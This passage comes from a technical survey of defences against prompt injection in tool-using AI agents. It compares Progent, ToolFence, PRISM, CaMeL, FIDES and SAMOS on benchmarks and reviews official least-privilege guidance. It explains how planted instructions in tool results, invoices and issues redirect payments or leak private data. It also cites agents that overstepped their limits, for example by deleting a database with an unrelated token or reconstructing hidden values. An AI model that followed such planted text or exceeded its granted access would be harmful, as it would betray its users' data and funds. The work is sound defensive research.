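and an expansion otherwise. There are far too many possible calls to compare them one at a time. Progent instead turns both policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new rules accept and the old rules reject. If there are none, the change is a narrowing and takes effect immediately.

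Lowering the plumber's limit from £120 to £100 narrows the policy, because every payment within the new limit was already allowed. Adding `STRANGER-07` to the permitted recipients expands the policy, since the solver can produce a payment to that account as a counterexample. Replacing `PLUMBER-01` with `STRANGER-07` also expands it, even though the number of permitted recipients stays at one.

Expansions of the policy need approval. The operator can send them to a person, approve them automatically for certain tools, or accept or reject all of them. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues prove and call "monotonic confinement". The property only concerns changes to the policy, so a first policy that is too broad can stay too broad for the whole task.

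*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results may cause the update mechanism to relax the policy, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver finds updates that expand what the policy allows, which answers the first objection if those expansions are then handled sensibly, but not if a tired user approves them all. Still, the user sees far fewer prompts than in Claude Code's Manual mode, because only 6% of the policy updates in Shi and colleagues' main tests were expansions.

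### Progent's results on AgentDojo

Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. Each agent gets an ordinary task from its user, while the data its tools return contains an instruction planted by an attacker. AgentDojo separately scores whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's instruction.

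| Model running the agent | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o wrote the policies in all three cases. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write policies for the GPT-4o agent, and attack success stayed below 5% whichever model wrote them.

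According to Shi and colleagues, the GPT-4o agent completed about as many of its users' tasks with Progent as without it, and other models lost little or nothing when there was no attack. In *PRISM*, a separate team, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), ran Progent on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, and average task success fell from 79.4% with full access to 76.3%. They wrote the policies themselves, one template for each class of task, and were comparing Progent with their own system, so the figure may slightly understate Progent's performance. Having it is still more informative than relying on the developers' results alone.

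The 1.0% result doesn't depend on the solver. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in their main test, so detecting an expansion didn't affect the result. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5% with updates switched off, presumably because most AgentDojo requests make clear what the agent has to do.

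Rejecting every expansion stopped slightly more attacks than approving them all, and human review stopped every attack. But that last result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never accept a payment rule that didn't limit the recipient. Judging by Anthropic's paid testers, most real users are probably closer to the careless one.

Progent's AgentDojo policies also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the result is good evidence about harmful actions but weak evidence about the excess reading that Zhang and colleagues measured. Newer models follow fewer injected instructions even without Progent, as the rows for Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta-SecAlign-70B suggest, so Progent has less to prevent.

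On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), model-written policies cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written policies reduced the rate to zero because a person could specify which tools to trust.

### Limiting where an argument comes from

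Progent handles the payment to the plumber easily because the user gave the account number. If the user had instead asked the agent to pay whoever the invoice names, the initial policy couldn't have included the number. Progent would have to either allow any recipient or widen the policy after the agent had read the invoice, when other untrusted text could influence the change.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, get around this by fixing the source of the account number in advance. Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into permissions. It sees only the request and tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed. Each permission covers one tool and one kind of effect, such as a payment, and states how often the agent may use it. For each argument, the permission requires one of three things:

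- an exact value, taken from the user's request or another trusted record;
- a value from a named field in the output of a named tool;
- nothing in particular, if the argument isn't sensitive.

In the invoice example, the recipient would have to match the account field in the file the user pointed to. If an email tells the agent to use another account, the tool and the amount are still right, but ToolFence blocks the payment because the recipient didn't come from that file. It also blocks a second payment to the correct account if the permission was for one use, which the plumber's policy did not do. An attacker who can alter the invoice itself would still get paid.

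ToolFence also needs a way to extend its plan. When a proposed call has no matching permission, another isolated model reviews it and can add a permission for the current task. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks it like any other. Text in a tool's result can supply a value for an argument but can't directly create a permission.

Li and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen3-max:

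| Benchmark | Type of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Instructions in tool results, poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

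One of the defences they compared it with reminds the model of the user's request. For Qwen3-max, this reduced attack success from 21.2% to 9.6% on AgentDojo, but only from 76.3% to 72.1% on AgentLAB, which simulates a patient attacker.

Most of ToolFence's protection comes from its checks on sensitive arguments. With Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, 5.1% of attacks succeeded with these checks in place and 24.0% succeeded without them, while the agent completed almost the same share of its tasks either way. CaMeL tracks the source of every value more strictly, but it takes much longer to run.

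ToolFence's evaluation doesn't include Progent. Both systems reduce attack success to near zero on AgentDojo, but they were tested with different models and different sets of attacks, so the results don't show which is better. The argument for ToolFence is its design, which can express limits that a Progent rule can't.

### Finding out which tools a task needs

In both systems a model guesses what a task requires, and the guess may be poor. Zhang and colleagues found that even a correct list of tools stops working once someone adds unnecessary ones.

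Luo and colleagues replaced the guess with an experiment. Their system, PRISM, runs a task in a sandbox with some tools taken away and records whether the agent can still finish. The necessity of a tool is the difference it makes:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

One of their examples is an operations assistant with 47 tools that has to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, the success rate dropped from 93% to 5%, and without the tool for creating issues, it dropped to 8%. Taking away the terminal made no measurable difference, and the agent read a copy of the logs with the cloud tool instead. With full access, the agent had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of its runs, so an administrator who looked only at past usage would probably have kept it.

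With the reduced set, an attacker who plants text in a log can reach only one high-risk tool, the one that creates issues. Even that tool may be too risky if outsiders can read the issue tracker, because the agent could copy a log into it.

Nobody can test every combination of 47 tools, so PRISM trains a model on 512 runs per benchmark and uses it to predict the outcome for other combinations. It then groups similar tasks into roles. At the start of a session, an agent gets one role's tools, based only on the task description. If two roles seem about equally suitable, the agent gets the tools they share and the user has to confirm the rest, which happened in 6.8% of sessions.

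| | Full access | Progent, as run by Luo and colleagues | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools available | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Task success | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo injection cases with a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

PRISM removed 78.3% of the tools, and task success fell by 1.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The first two rows are averages across three benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools, run with four models from 2024. Results were weakest on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools, where PRISM's task success was 71.3%.

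The 20.5% for Progent isn't comparable to Shi and colleagues' 1.0%, because Luo and colleagues counted any high-risk action in an injection case, whether or not the attack succeeded, and used hand-written templates instead of a policy for each request.

They also compared PRISM with less demanding ways of predicting whether an agent could manage with a given set of tools. PRISM's predictions were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, compared with 76.4% for an analysis of how the tools' inputs and outputs fit together, 72.1% for asking the model itself, and 66.8% for counting past calls. The model's 72.1% is a reason for caution about any system that has a model write the policy, although Progent's model can make up for allowing an unnecessary tool by tightly limiting its arguments.

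PRISM removes most of the tools, but its accuracy fell to 81.4% when it had to predict the effect of doing so. Its experiments also need tasks that stay roughly the same over time and a sandbox that behaves like the real services. An organisation whose agents sort invoices all day could meet both conditions. For a general assistant, PRISM would have to send many unfamiliar requests to the user.

PRISM decides which tools an agent gets, not what it may do with them. In Luo and colleagues' tests, most of the attacks that still worked were in tasks that needed permission to change something. It makes sense to combine the approaches, because PRISM can remove the terminal for a whole class of tasks and a policy like Progent's can restrict who receives each payment.

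### Wrong refusals

A policy that refuses every call stops every attack, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of how the policy affects legitimate work. The usual measure is task completion. The false refusal rate, the share of legitimate calls that the check blocks, is more direct, because an agent can sometimes complete a task another way after a refusal.

Small error rates add up over the calls in a task, as they do for auto mode's classifier. If a check wrongly refuses 1% of calls, about 9.6% of ten-call tasks will have at least one wrong refusal.

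Li and colleagues measured how often ToolFence's permissions let through unauthorised proposals and how often they refused legitimate ones. Of 285 unauthorised proposals, a check on the tool's name alone let through 89%. Adding limits on the source of arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to 1.75%. None of these checks refused any of the 227 legitimate proposals. These results are encouraging, but real requests are likely to be messier. The researchers added some of the legitimate proposals to the set themselves, as well as the calls at the wrong stage and the repeated calls that account for most of the improvement.

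Another of their experiments shows that wrong refusals can keep an agent from completing tasks. When they stopped ToolFence from adding permissions during a task, leaving it with a fixed plan written at the start, the share of tasks completed under attack on ASB fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. An agent with no protection completed 40.1%. The attack success rate barely changed, from 5.1% to 4.8%.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, found a bigger drop. They work for Redpanda, a data company that uses a similar design in production. They put a proxy between agents and simulated versions of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. The proxy can refuse a call, narrow a query, or remove fields from the answer. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and whoever builds an agent can only reduce it.

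In 3,621 trials with four models, the proxy cut serious failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. A serious failure meant that protected data reached the agent or its answer, or that a forbidden change went through. The share of requests the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but some of the work they had completed without the proxy exposed data they weren't supposed to see. When Millstone and colleagues counted only useful work that broke no rule, completion rose by about 22 percentage points with the proxy. That measure is fairer for a company that wants its rules followed, though users who just want an answer will notice that fewer requests are fulfilled.

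### Delay

Checking a call against written rules takes very little time, and most of the delay comes from the extra models that write or extend the policy. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, ToolFence increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. On ASB, ToolFence took 1.8 times as long as no defence, while having a model judge every call took 3.6 times as long and let slightly more attacks through.

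ToolFence saves some of this time by remembering which kinds of permission its reviewer has approved, but not the recipients or amounts. Switching off this memory doubled the number of reviews per task, from 0.9 to 1.8. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered decisions. Their objection applies here only to the reviewer's judgement that the kind of call was reasonable, because ToolFence still checks the arguments of each new call.

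### Ambiguous requests

A policy can be precise only if the user's request is precise. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task may lead Progent to allow more than the minimum. Like the agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model that writes the policy has to decide whether "an update on my finances" includes the savings account. A broad interpretation gives the agent access it may not need, and a narrow one causes refusals or requests for approval.

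Asking the user is probably the best solution when the request is vague and the data is sensitive. It is easier to answer one question well about what the user wants, before the agent reads any untrusted text, than a string of later questions about individual calls. Among the instructions that didn't require knowing the right answer in advance, Zhang and colleagues' clarifying prompt came closest to the exact number of tools. A test in which somebody answered the question would show how much of the lost work can be recovered.

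A user's request can be precise but misleading. All five unauthorised proposals that passed ToolFence's full set of checks came from one AgentDojo task, in which the user's request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number comes from the user, the most trusted source, no check on its origin can catch it.

### Harmful calls that satisfy every rule

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If a user asks an agent to book a hotel, a planted review can steer it from one legitimate hotel to another, and the booking tool and its arguments look right. They removed two attacks of this kind from AgentDojo before testing Progent. Progent also doesn't check the text the agent writes to its user, so an attacker can still get the agent to give a false summary.

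In AgentLAB's attacks, the attacker spreads text across several records so that the harmful step seems to follow from the task's legitimate ones. According to Li and colleagues, ToolFence's reviewer may then approve a permission that is too broad. ToolFence's 29.4% failure rate was still the lowest of the defences they tested with Qwen3-max, which suggests that these attacks are hard to stop with permissions.

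Limits on data can fail in a similar way. In four of Millstone and colleagues' trials with the proxy, the agent pieced together the exact protected value from other information and included it in its final answer, even though the proxy had kept that value out of its context. In another trial, the agent used the number of rows returned by filtered queries to learn about data it couldn't see.

Progent and ToolFence also assume that the person making the request is honest. In GitLost, the person who wrote the public issue was in effect the user. A model that wrote a policy from that issue would probably have allowed the agent to read the README in every repository, because that was the request. The maintainer would still have needed a fixed limit on which repositories the agent could access.

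If the agent did have to read the private repository for some other purpose, a rule for the comment tool wouldn't help much, because it could check the comment's text but not where that text came from. GitHub's threat-detection job has the same limitation.

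## CaMeL and FIDES: deciding access by where data came from

GitLost's workflow allowed the agent to read a private README and to post a public comment, but nobody meant it to put the README's contents in the comment. Checking either call alone can't prevent that, so after the agent reads text, the software has to keep track of where that text came from.

Information-flow control uses labels on data to decide access. A label records who may see the data or how far its source is trusted. Computer scientists have studied this approach since the 1970s, and in 2025 two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, applied it to AI agents.

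### The rules for reading and writing

GitHub Next states the rules in terms of sets. Each piece of data has a set of secrecy tags and a set of integrity tags, and so do the agent and every place it can write to. A secrecy tag names a restricted source, such as a private repository. An integrity tag gives a reason for trust, such as a maintainer's approval. If *S* stands for secrecy tags and *I* for integrity tags, the rules are:

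| | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may read data if | *S*(data) ⊆ *S*(agent) | *I*(data) ⊇ *I*(agent) |
| The agent may write to a place if | *S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(place) | *I*(place) ⊆ *I*(agent) |

An agent can read data only if it has all of the data's secrecy tags, and it can write only to places whose secrecy tags include all of its own. Information can therefore move from public places to private ones but not back.

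An agent can read only data that has all of the agent's own integrity tags. For example, a coding agent tagged `approved` can read code tagged `approved` and `merged`, but not a stranger's issue, which has no integrity tags. It can post a comment, which requires no tags, but it can't write to a branch that requires `merged`, because its work may be based on material that nobody has merged.

If GitLost's private repository, `testlocal`, has a secrecy tag of the same name and public places have none, the secrecy rules give these results:

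| Agent's step | Agent with no tags, ∅ | Agent with {`testlocal`} |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public issue, ∅ | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the private README, {`testlocal`} | Refused | Allowed |
| Post a public comment, ∅ | Allowed | Refused |

The agent that can read the README fails at the last step, because {`testlocal`} is not a subset of the empty set. It fails whether a planted instruction or the model's own mistake led to the comment.

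But that agent can't post anything in public, not even a thank-you unrelated to the README. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by labelling individual values, either as well as the whole agent or instead of it.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading anything

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead, and the privileged model refers to its answers by name without seeing them.

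Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the CaMeL team found in his pattern. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An attacker who can edit the notes can't make the agent call an extra tool, but they can replace Bob's address with their own, and the privileged model will send the document there.

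CaMeL handles the same request in five steps:

1. The privileged model gets the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no files. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
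4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value derived from another one inherits its labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy to the labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions.

In simplified notation, the program could be:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
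name    = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
doc     = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

A policy for `send_email` might require the recipient to have permission to read the attachment. If the attacker has swapped the address, the check fails, and CaMeL can refuse the call or ask the user. If the attacker has changed the document's name instead, the intended recipient may get the wrong file, but only one they have permission to read.

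Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be a small one running on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then never receives the contents of the files.

### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual loop in which the model picks its next tool call after seeing the last result. It also tracks a label for the model's context, which starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model might see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which strangers can write.

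The model can pass a variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it adds its label to the context, which can block later calls.

A secrecy label in FIDES can be a list of people. When the agent combines two sources, the result's readers are the people on both lists:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one report, and Ben, Chen and Dee may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. The agent may send the summary to a chat channel only if everyone in the channel may read it. This rule would help with South's example of the chief financial officer's agent.

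FIDES also limits how much information the agent's model reads from untrusted data. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The agent's model has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A one-word answer can't contain planted instructions, so a policy can accept it even from an untrusted source. The email's sender still controls whether the answer is yes and what goes into the calendar.

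### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and o1. The attack tests used GPT-4o. With label checks off, an ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly, such as calls that the policy had blocked.

These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four areas:

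| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, label checks | 50% | 61% |

With its label checks on, FIDES with o1 falls about 23 percentage points short of the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest and report a gap of 6.3 points, but that comparison turns off the checks, which are the part of FIDES that guarantees security. FIDES still does clearly better than an ordinary agent with the same checks, and the stronger model made better use of it.

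The security result depends partly on how the researchers labelled the test data. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator labelling real data wouldn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

The test policies also checked whether the decision to make a call was trusted, but mostly ignored the integrity labels of the call's arguments. Under those policies, the agent could still have sent Bob's document to the attacker's address, because the decision to send an email came from the user. FIDES can also require a trusted recipient, and operators should probably turn on that requirement for payments and email.

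### CaMeL with newer and smaller models

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Two later studies tested it with other models.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL in each one. They used no label policies, so their results show only what comes from fixing the plan in advance. Each figure is based on 949 attacks:

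| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. For those two, that is a large loss compared with the few attacks CaMeL prevented on AgentDojo. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and well known. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 isn't immune just because none of these attacks succeeded against it, since participants in a large competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

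In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with its original policies on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. They compared it with Progent and with their own system, CapLite, which allows a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target.

| | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per task |
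|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL's security held up even with weak models, and 17 of its 20 security failures involved a single model. But small models often can't write the program CaMeL needs. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and one model usually returned no code. Progent, by contrast, still ran when its policy was badly written, and let attacks through. These results come from Xu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system but used the CaMeL team's own code. The pattern also fits Peters-Gill and colleagues' finding that CaMeL reduces stronger models' performance less.

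### Labels lost between agents

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, attacks got past CaMeL only when one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

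Each agent had followed its own plan, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next, much as the invoice email did in Surapani and colleagues' payment example. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and labels stay attached to the data. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, and task success on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

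### SAMOS: labels at an MCP gateway

CaMeL and FIDES both replace the part of the agent that plans. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), presents SAMOS, which leaves the agent unchanged and checks its calls at a gateway in front of the MCP servers. A developer or administrator separately labels what each tool reads and what it writes as high or low confidentiality. The gateway keeps one label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

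Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the 2025 GitHub MCP leak. When the agent lists the issues in the public repository, the session becomes low. When the planted issue then leads the agent to try to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the read. The secrecy rules don't require blocking this early, since they would allow the read and block the public pull request afterwards. Blocking the read is safer if the agent has other ways to send data out, but it prevents legitimate work, such as using private design notes to answer a public bug report.

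A single label on a tool is too coarse when the tool reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the confidentiality of what it returns or splitting the tool into public and private versions. Splitting it relies on the model to pick the right version. The gateway also mustn't let a session's confidentiality label drop from high back to low, or an agent could read a private file, list some public issues, and then post the file.

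SAMOS and Invariant Labs' one-repository rule both need another way to group calls now that MCP has dropped protocol sessions. The thesis includes one case study and no benchmark, so we don't know how much ordinary work the gateway would block.

### When labels spread

Once a model has read one untrusted email, anything it writes might reflect that email, so a cautious system labels all its later calls untrusted. This is why label checks reduced the ordinary agent's success so much in Costa and colleagues' tests. With GPT-4o, it fell from 93% to 20% on Slack tasks and from 99% to 38% on banking tasks. Success on travel tasks hardly fell, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing.

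Hiding data in variables brought Slack tasks back up to 48% and banking tasks to 53%. Some of the remaining failures came from unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the agent still listed all the channels. Strangers could have written those names, so reading the list made the context untrusted, which blocked the next step. An unnecessary read of the kind Zhang and colleagues counted can therefore make an agent lose permissions it needs.

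Secrecy labels have the same problem. Each new document can only shorten the list of people who may see the result, and after a long session the user may be the only one left.

A system can limit how far labels spread by working out which messages influenced a response and regenerating it from those alone. Costa and colleagues mention this approach but didn't test it. Ntousakis suggests opening a separate session with a second agent to fetch public information. CaMeL can ask the user to approve a blocked call, but its developers acknowledge that users tire of such requests.

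Even with strict labels, some information leaks. Suppose an agent posts a public notice only if a private file lists a project as cancelled. The notice may contain nothing from the file, but anyone who sees it learns that the project was cancelled. FIDES doesn't block these indirect leaks, because that would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a similar criticism of CaMeL, whose interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even when that value depends on an untrusted condition.

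### When the plan depends on the data

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If a user says "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", nobody can write the program before reading the list. Untrusted data can determine which branch of a CaMeL program runs, but it can't add a step that the privileged model didn't foresee. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this limitation.

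The program also has to process results that the privileged model hasn't seen. The researchers had to add each tool's output format to its description so that the programs would work. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinating agent's program continued without accounting for the change.

FIDES can react to the data it finds only by opening variables. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its office tasks. A typical banking task asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment.

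That refusal is correct under the policy. An agent that follows any instruction in a file is controlled by whoever wrote the file, and better planning by the model can't change that. For the payment to go through, the user has to approve it or someone has to decide to trust the file.

### The work of labelling

Somebody has to label every source, and the software can't check whether a label is right. In GitHub's design, each service has a component called a guard that assigns the labels, using information such as which accounts are collaborators on a repository. A separate monitor compares the sets of tags. The comparison doesn't depend on what the tags mean, so adding a service such as Jira requires a new guard but no change to the monitor.

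A guard can make the wrong decision if its information about the data is incomplete or wrong. Costa and colleagues treated only an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although somebody may have shared it more widely. GitHub Next warns that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments will count as approved. An operator could also mark a document as trusted after a program scans it for planted instructions, but the guarantee then depends on how reliably the scanner detects them.

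Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which the CaMeL paper lists among its main limitations. Willison says he is nervous about ordinary users thinking about security policies, because he still struggles with Amazon's permission system after two decades of working on application security. He hopes for well-chosen defaults.

Default labels can also be wrong. FIDES normally labels the user's request as trusted. Its test policy for messages lets data go to people outside the data's list of readers if the decision to send came only from trusted text, on the assumption that the user meant to share it. If the operator of a workflow like GitLost's left a stranger's issue labelled as trusted, FIDES could post the private README just as GitHub's agent did.

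## What official and vendor guidance asks for

Whoever sets up an agent has to decide how narrow its tokens, rules and labels should be. In 2026, agencies from five countries published joint advice on this, and industry groups and vendors have also issued their own guidance. All of these documents endorse least privilege, but they differ on whose identity an agent should use and leave many choices about a particular task to the operator.

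### Who wrote the joint guidance, and whether it binds anyone

The main official document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

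The agencies' guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. Its advice on designing an agent's identity is mainly for developers, and its advice on managing the agent's privileges is mainly for vendors and operators. A company buying an agent can still use the design chapter as a checklist.

None of this guidance is binding. The agencies present their measures as recommendations, and a disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. NSA only encourages organisations, including those in the defence sector, to adopt the measures. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), tells clients to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduce the risks.

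The broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this would rule out many coding agents that companies already use. The document's conclusion more mildly advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. The document doesn't define low risk, but it tells organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and whether someone can reverse them. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the low-risk limit in advice to individuals.

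### An identity for each agent and a register of them all

The agencies want developers to give every agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Agents should use mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identities, whenever they call a service or another agent. This rules out agents that use their users' tokens.

The operator should also keep a trusted registry that links each agent to its authorised roles, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. The agencies recommend a similar registry for third-party components, and an approved list of tools and versions.

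A register of agents helps find agents that nobody remembers deploying, but it is less useful for finding credentials an agent might come across. PocketOS could have registered its coding agent correctly and still lost its database, because the agent used a token that Crane had created for managing web domains. An inventory of access therefore needs to include the credentials on the agent's machine, which the agencies' registry doesn't explicitly cover.

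### Privileges checked at every request

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance calls for giving agents only the privileges a task requires, limited to exact resources, operations and time periods. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. If one agent delegates work to another, the delegation should have an expiry time and leave a record of who granted what.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why a check at start-up isn't enough. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up customers' accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent relies on its earlier authorisation decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and, from there, reach the agents that handle billing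 and refunds.

The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. This is complete mediation in modern terms. The service would detect that a permission had been withdrawn since start-up, but the policy still has to be narrow. In the 2025 GitHub leak, GitHub checked every request and allowed them all because the token covered them.

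In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. Several of the recommendations would prevent this. The operator could verify who is making the request, keep agents in environments where they can't write to logs, or hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

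### Credentials that expire with the job

In an appendix on prerequisites, the agencies advise organisations to replace static secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and to revoke any extra rights for a sub-task as soon as the agent finishes it. For high-impact actions, they recommend just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when the agent needs them.

The guidance documents don't set a maximum credential lifetime in minutes or hours, which is sensible because jobs vary so much. But services often set fixed lifetimes. GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, so when a job takes five minutes, the operator has to revoke the token to follow the advice that access should end with the job. An agent that monitors a system all year has no obvious end to its job, so the operator has to decide how to divide the work.

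The agencies also want an agent to supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call, which a thief who had copied only a token couldn't do. This would have hindered the Drift thieves if the services had required such proof and Salesloft had stored the keys separately from the tokens.

### Who decides which actions need approval

Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, designers or operators should decide when a person has to approve an action, rather than leaving that decision to the agent. Examples of actions that may need approval include system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high.

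Approval by several agents is the weaker safeguard because agents that run on the same model and read the same planted text may make the same mistake. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

Claude Code's auto mode fits this advice only partly. The agencies recommend a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and auto mode's classifier resembles this. But in auto mode a model also decides whether many actions go ahead without the user. An operator can keep that decision for the actions that matter by writing ask rules for them.

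The chapter on human approval doesn't discuss people who approve requests without reading them. That is a serious omission, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers refused.

### OWASP's three kinds of excess

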